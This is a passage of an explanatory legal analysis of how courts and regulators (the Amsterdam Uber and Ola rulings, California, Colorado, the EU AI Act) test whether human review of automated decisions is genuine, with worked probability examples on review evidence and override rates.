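The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with a similar question on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers from the UK and Portugal brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't apply if a human has a real part in the decision.

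Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their work on the app. It said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that specialist staff in Kraków, Poland, then investigated, two of whom had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

The appeal court wanted evidence of what the staff had contributed. Uber hadn't made clear their qualifications and knowledge, and the drivers hadn't been able to give their side. The court concluded that the human involvement in the dismissals was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". It ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the drivers and rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding the explanation.

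Uber had the burden of showing that its staff's work was meaningful, and its description of the procedure wasn't enough. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that nobody in Kraków read the files. More useful evidence would have included case notes, training records, the times staff opened each file, and examples of drivers the software had flagged but reviewers had cleared.

Two approvals aren't necessarily better proof than one. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of false alarms, the pair will miss about 9%, but if the second reviewer follows the first, the pair will still miss 30%. An auditor would need to know whether the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's answer.

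The Ola ruling dealt more with the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles Ola used in allocating work than with the role of its staff. The court ordered Ola to give drivers meaningful information about these scores and profiles. In 2021 the lower court had already found that Ola's software made deductions from one driver's pay without human involvement. Nobody expects a person to approve every ride, so most of these decisions would count as exemptions by design. The GDPR still requires a company to explain a significant automated decision, even if the company always intended to make it without a person.

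Obtaining the explanation took longer, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying with the order on automated dismissals.

### California's three-part test

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply when software substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a company uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

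1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Colorado's hiring manager who reads work samples and interviews everyone would probably pass, so California's rules wouldn't apply to the decision. The manager who hires the top name without looking at anything else would fail the second part.

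California's test largely overlaps with Colorado's list of rebuttal evidence, but it has no presumption that a score influenced the person who saw it. It also doesn't mention time. A manager with 30 seconds per candidate might have the knowledge and authority but not enough time to do the analysis, and an auditor would have to raise that problem under the second part of the test.

CCIA, a technology industry group, complains in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. California's rules also exempt many smaller companies, while Colorado's apply to organisations of any size. A national employer that wants one procedure for both states would have to design it for Colorado's broader rule.

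### Logs and overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, to be designed for oversight. They must be able to record events automatically (Article 12) and let people understand their limits, override their output and stop them (Article 14). Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 26).

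These duties make a real review possible, but they don't generally require proof that it happened. An organisation could have capable software and a trained overseer who approves everything unread, and the logs might record only the software's events.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The log must record who verified the result, so a missing name would be easy to spot, but the log wouldn't have to include the reason it was missing.

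The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing its high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Six months is a short time to keep evidence. Lawyers noticed the fault in Australia's payment cancellations 17 months after it began. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would by then have lost the records from the first 11 months.

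### Who has to record why there was no review

None of these laws requires a company to give a reason every time software decides without a person.

| Law | What it asks about human review | Does it require a reason when there was none? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Evidence to rebut the presumption; a detailed record of reviews that people request (August draft) | Only if the company refuses a requested review (August draft) |
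| California | Whether the person's involvement passes the three-part test | No |
| GDPR, as applied in Amsterdam | Evidence that staff had a real part in the decision | No |
| EU AI Act | Trained overseers and event logs; names of verifiers for remote biometric identification | No |

Colorado comes closest to distinguishing intended exemptions from skipped reviews. Its August draft requires the notice to a rejected person to describe the role of any human reviewer, and several of its sample notices state that an automated system was the sole basis for a decision. The person can learn from such a notice that nobody reviewed the case, but not whether someone should have, because a company could send the same notice in either situation.

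The notice is also required only for decisions that go against the person. If the grants office in the first section were in Colorado, it wouldn't have to send one for claims it paid in full. Its 670 exempt claims and 60 skipped reviews could still have the same "No review" entry. Canada's published assessments can at least show which types of decision a department meant to exempt, but an organisation that wants to explain individual cases has to add the reasons to its log on its own initiative.

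### Better evidence or more paperwork

Companies that must prove human review will probably keep records they might otherwise discard. Seyfarth, a law firm, advised that either of Colorado's August standards could require organisations to preserve evidence of independent human judgement. Such records are useful only if a real review is much more likely to produce them than a fake one.

If *r* is the share of decisions that got a real review, *a* the share of those that have a certain record and *b* the share of other decisions that have it, then:

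chance that a decision with the record got a real review = r × a ÷ [r × a + (1 − r) × b]

Suppose managers really reviewed 60% of an employer's decisions.

| Record | Real reviews that have it | Other decisions that have it | Chance that the review was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticked box: "I used my own judgement" | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| Dated interview notes | 95% | 10% | 93% |
| Dated interview notes, once staff learn that the company needs them | 95% | 60% | 70% |

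The ticked box barely raises the 60% an auditor would have assumed without it. Interview notes are much better evidence, but they become less useful when staff start writing them to satisfy the rule. A written justification has the same weakness, especially since a manager can ask an AI model to draft one from the candidate's file.

Evidence is harder to fake when someone outside the review can confirm it. An auditor could choose 50 hiring decisions at random and ask the candidates whether the interviews happened and roughly how long they lasted. Records that other systems create anyway, such as calendar entries and the times when documents were opened, are also more reliable than a statement the manager writes for the file. These records still can't show how carefully the manager thought about the candidates' answers.

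Small employers may find all of this expensive, but a shop that hires two people a year could keep the interview notes in a folder. A company that rejects 50,000 applicants can't document a half-hour review of each. It would do better to admit that software makes the early decisions, send the notices, and spend its reviewers' time on applicants who ask for a review and a random sample of the rest.

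### When disagreement counts as evidence

A decision that departs from the software's output is good evidence that the output didn't determine that decision, but weaker evidence about the company's other decisions. A manager who overrides the software once a month and accepts the rest without reading it can truthfully produce examples of disagreement.

In Poland's jobseeker system, agreeing with the algorithm was less work than disagreeing. Colorado's rules create the opposite incentive, because disagreeing with the score is itself some evidence of an independent review, and a manager who agrees needs other evidence. A company worried about the presumption might encourage its managers to disagree more often.

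That could make decisions worse. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 900 are right. A manager who overrides 50 at random will correct about five errors and reverse about 45 right answers, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to about 140. A careful manager who also overrides 50, and is right about 40 of them, reduces it to 70. Both managers have an override rate of 5%. The physicians in the heart sound study had the same problem while the AI was mostly right.

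The effect on applicants may also be uneven. If a manager rejects someone the software rated highly, the company can cite the disagreement as evidence that the score had no material influence. If that argument succeeds, the rejected person loses the right to an explanation and a human review under this law, whether the manager disagreed after careful thought or out of prejudice.

The August draft used disagreement in a second way, by treating a full reversal of the original decision as an indication that a requested human review was meaningful. A confirmed decision could still be acceptable, as in the draft's credit card example. But if companies measured reviewers by how many decisions they reversed, reviewers could meet the target by reversing correct decisions.

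An auditor can check whether the overrides were right by arranging blind re-reviews of two random samples, one of cases where the manager disagreed with the software and one where the manager agreed. If most of the overrides are right and few errors remain among the agreements, the manager is probably improving the decisions. If the overrides are no better than chance, the company can show that the manager disagreed with the software, but not that the manager used judgement.
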